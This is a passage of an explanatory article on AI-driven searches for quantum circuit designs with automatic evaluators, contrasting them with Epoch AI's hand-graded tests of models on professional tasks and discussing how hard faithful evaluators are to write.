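The estimate may also leave out the time needed to move data between the quantum processor and the decoder. NVIDIA points out that this transfer has to be fast too. If the agents cut the calculation from 52 microseconds to 1, but moving the data takes another 5, the total falls from 57 to 6, a 9.5-fold improvement.

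A search makes estimation errors worse because it picks the designs that look best. If 100 designs are equally fast and each estimate is typically off by 10% in either direction, the best-looking design will appear about 25% faster than it is. Random errors of that size can't explain a 52-fold gain, but a simulator that consistently leaves out one source of delay could greatly exaggerate the gain.

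At $26 a run, a team can afford to check designs in stages. It could repeat the search 100 times for $2,600, run a slower and more accurate simulation on the ten best designs, and build only one or two of them. An approximate score is enough for the early stages if the final choice depends on a more accurate one.

### Work that a program can't grade

Much professional work has no automatic score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Grading these tasks took more work than running most benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can overstate what a model can do in a real job.

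In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

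Claude showed one of these habits in the circuit search too, where it tended to propose familiar designs. But the errors and scores it got from the evaluator gave it a reason to keep working. A model gets no comparable feedback when it writes a report that reads well but leaves out the most important result.

The model can't easily serve as the missing evaluator either. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a search that relied on them as judges would keep the wrong candidates.

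A person could do the grading, but only for a small number of attempts. One line of the circuit search could test 636 attempts in 53 hours. If a person needed half an hour to read and mark a report, marking that many would take about eight working weeks. Two experts might also disagree about which finding in a report matters most, whereas they would get the same gate count for a circuit.

The contrast isn't a controlled experiment, because the circuit search and Epoch's tests used different models and different baselines. Epoch compared the models with its staff, while Gu and colleagues compared Claude's circuits with published designs. Models also improve at work without an automatic score. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, so if the tasks and grading stayed the same, its successor gained 17 points within about a month. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid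 contractor at analysing a data centre. Without an automatic score, it is harder to improve a particular piece of work by repeated attempts, but a better model can still produce a better first attempt.

### Whether evaluators will be easy to build

One view of this evidence is that AI will progress fastest wherever people can build an evaluator. The successes already involve several models and very different problems. Besides the circuits from Claude and Gemini and IBM's chip, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor with one-tenth the error of conventionally optimized ones. These searches shared fairly general methods, so the next problem may need only a new evaluator.

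Evaluators can also be much easier to write than solutions. The reference function for point addition takes about three lines of Python, while experts spent years looking for better circuits. Once someone has written an evaluator, others can use it, as they did in the open challenge. DeepMind's Lean library can check algorithms that its authors never considered. Models are good at writing code, so they can help build new evaluators.

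The opposing view is that writing a faithful evaluator takes scarce human expertise. Kohli and his colleagues say that the researchers' job shifts to choosing problems, preparing faithful specifications and interpreting the results. Someone had to decide whether a fusion circuit could ignore impossible arrangements of electrons, and that decision made the largest saving possible. An agent also can't find an improvement that the specification excludes. For the enzyme, the researchers fixed how the circuit represents the energy formula, which ruled out the kind of change behind other recent gains in the field.

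Writing the evaluator becomes more important as searches get cheaper. If an expert spends a month on an evaluator and the search costs $26, nearly all the cost is the expert's time. A model can reduce the typing, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want, because no program can determine that by checking the specification against itself.

The two views differ on how quickly people can supply evaluators, but not on what the loop can do once it has one. The speed probably depends on the problem. A mathematician can read the formulas for point addition in a few minutes and be confident that they are right. For the fusion circuit, a physicist has to check the energy formula, the permitted error, the set of allowed states and the rules for counting gates. For a research report, someone would first have to define what makes a finding important, and nobody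 has a short definition that a program could apply.

Quantum circuits will soon provide a harder test, because Kohli and his colleagues want to extend their specifications to error-correcting codes, the routing of data between qubits and the physical layout of a machine. These determine whether a circuit with a low score runs well, and they differ between kinds of hardware. Automated searches could soon be designing circuits for each new machine if researchers can write reliable rules for it in days, but the searches will often be delayed if writing those rules takes a team of specialists several months.
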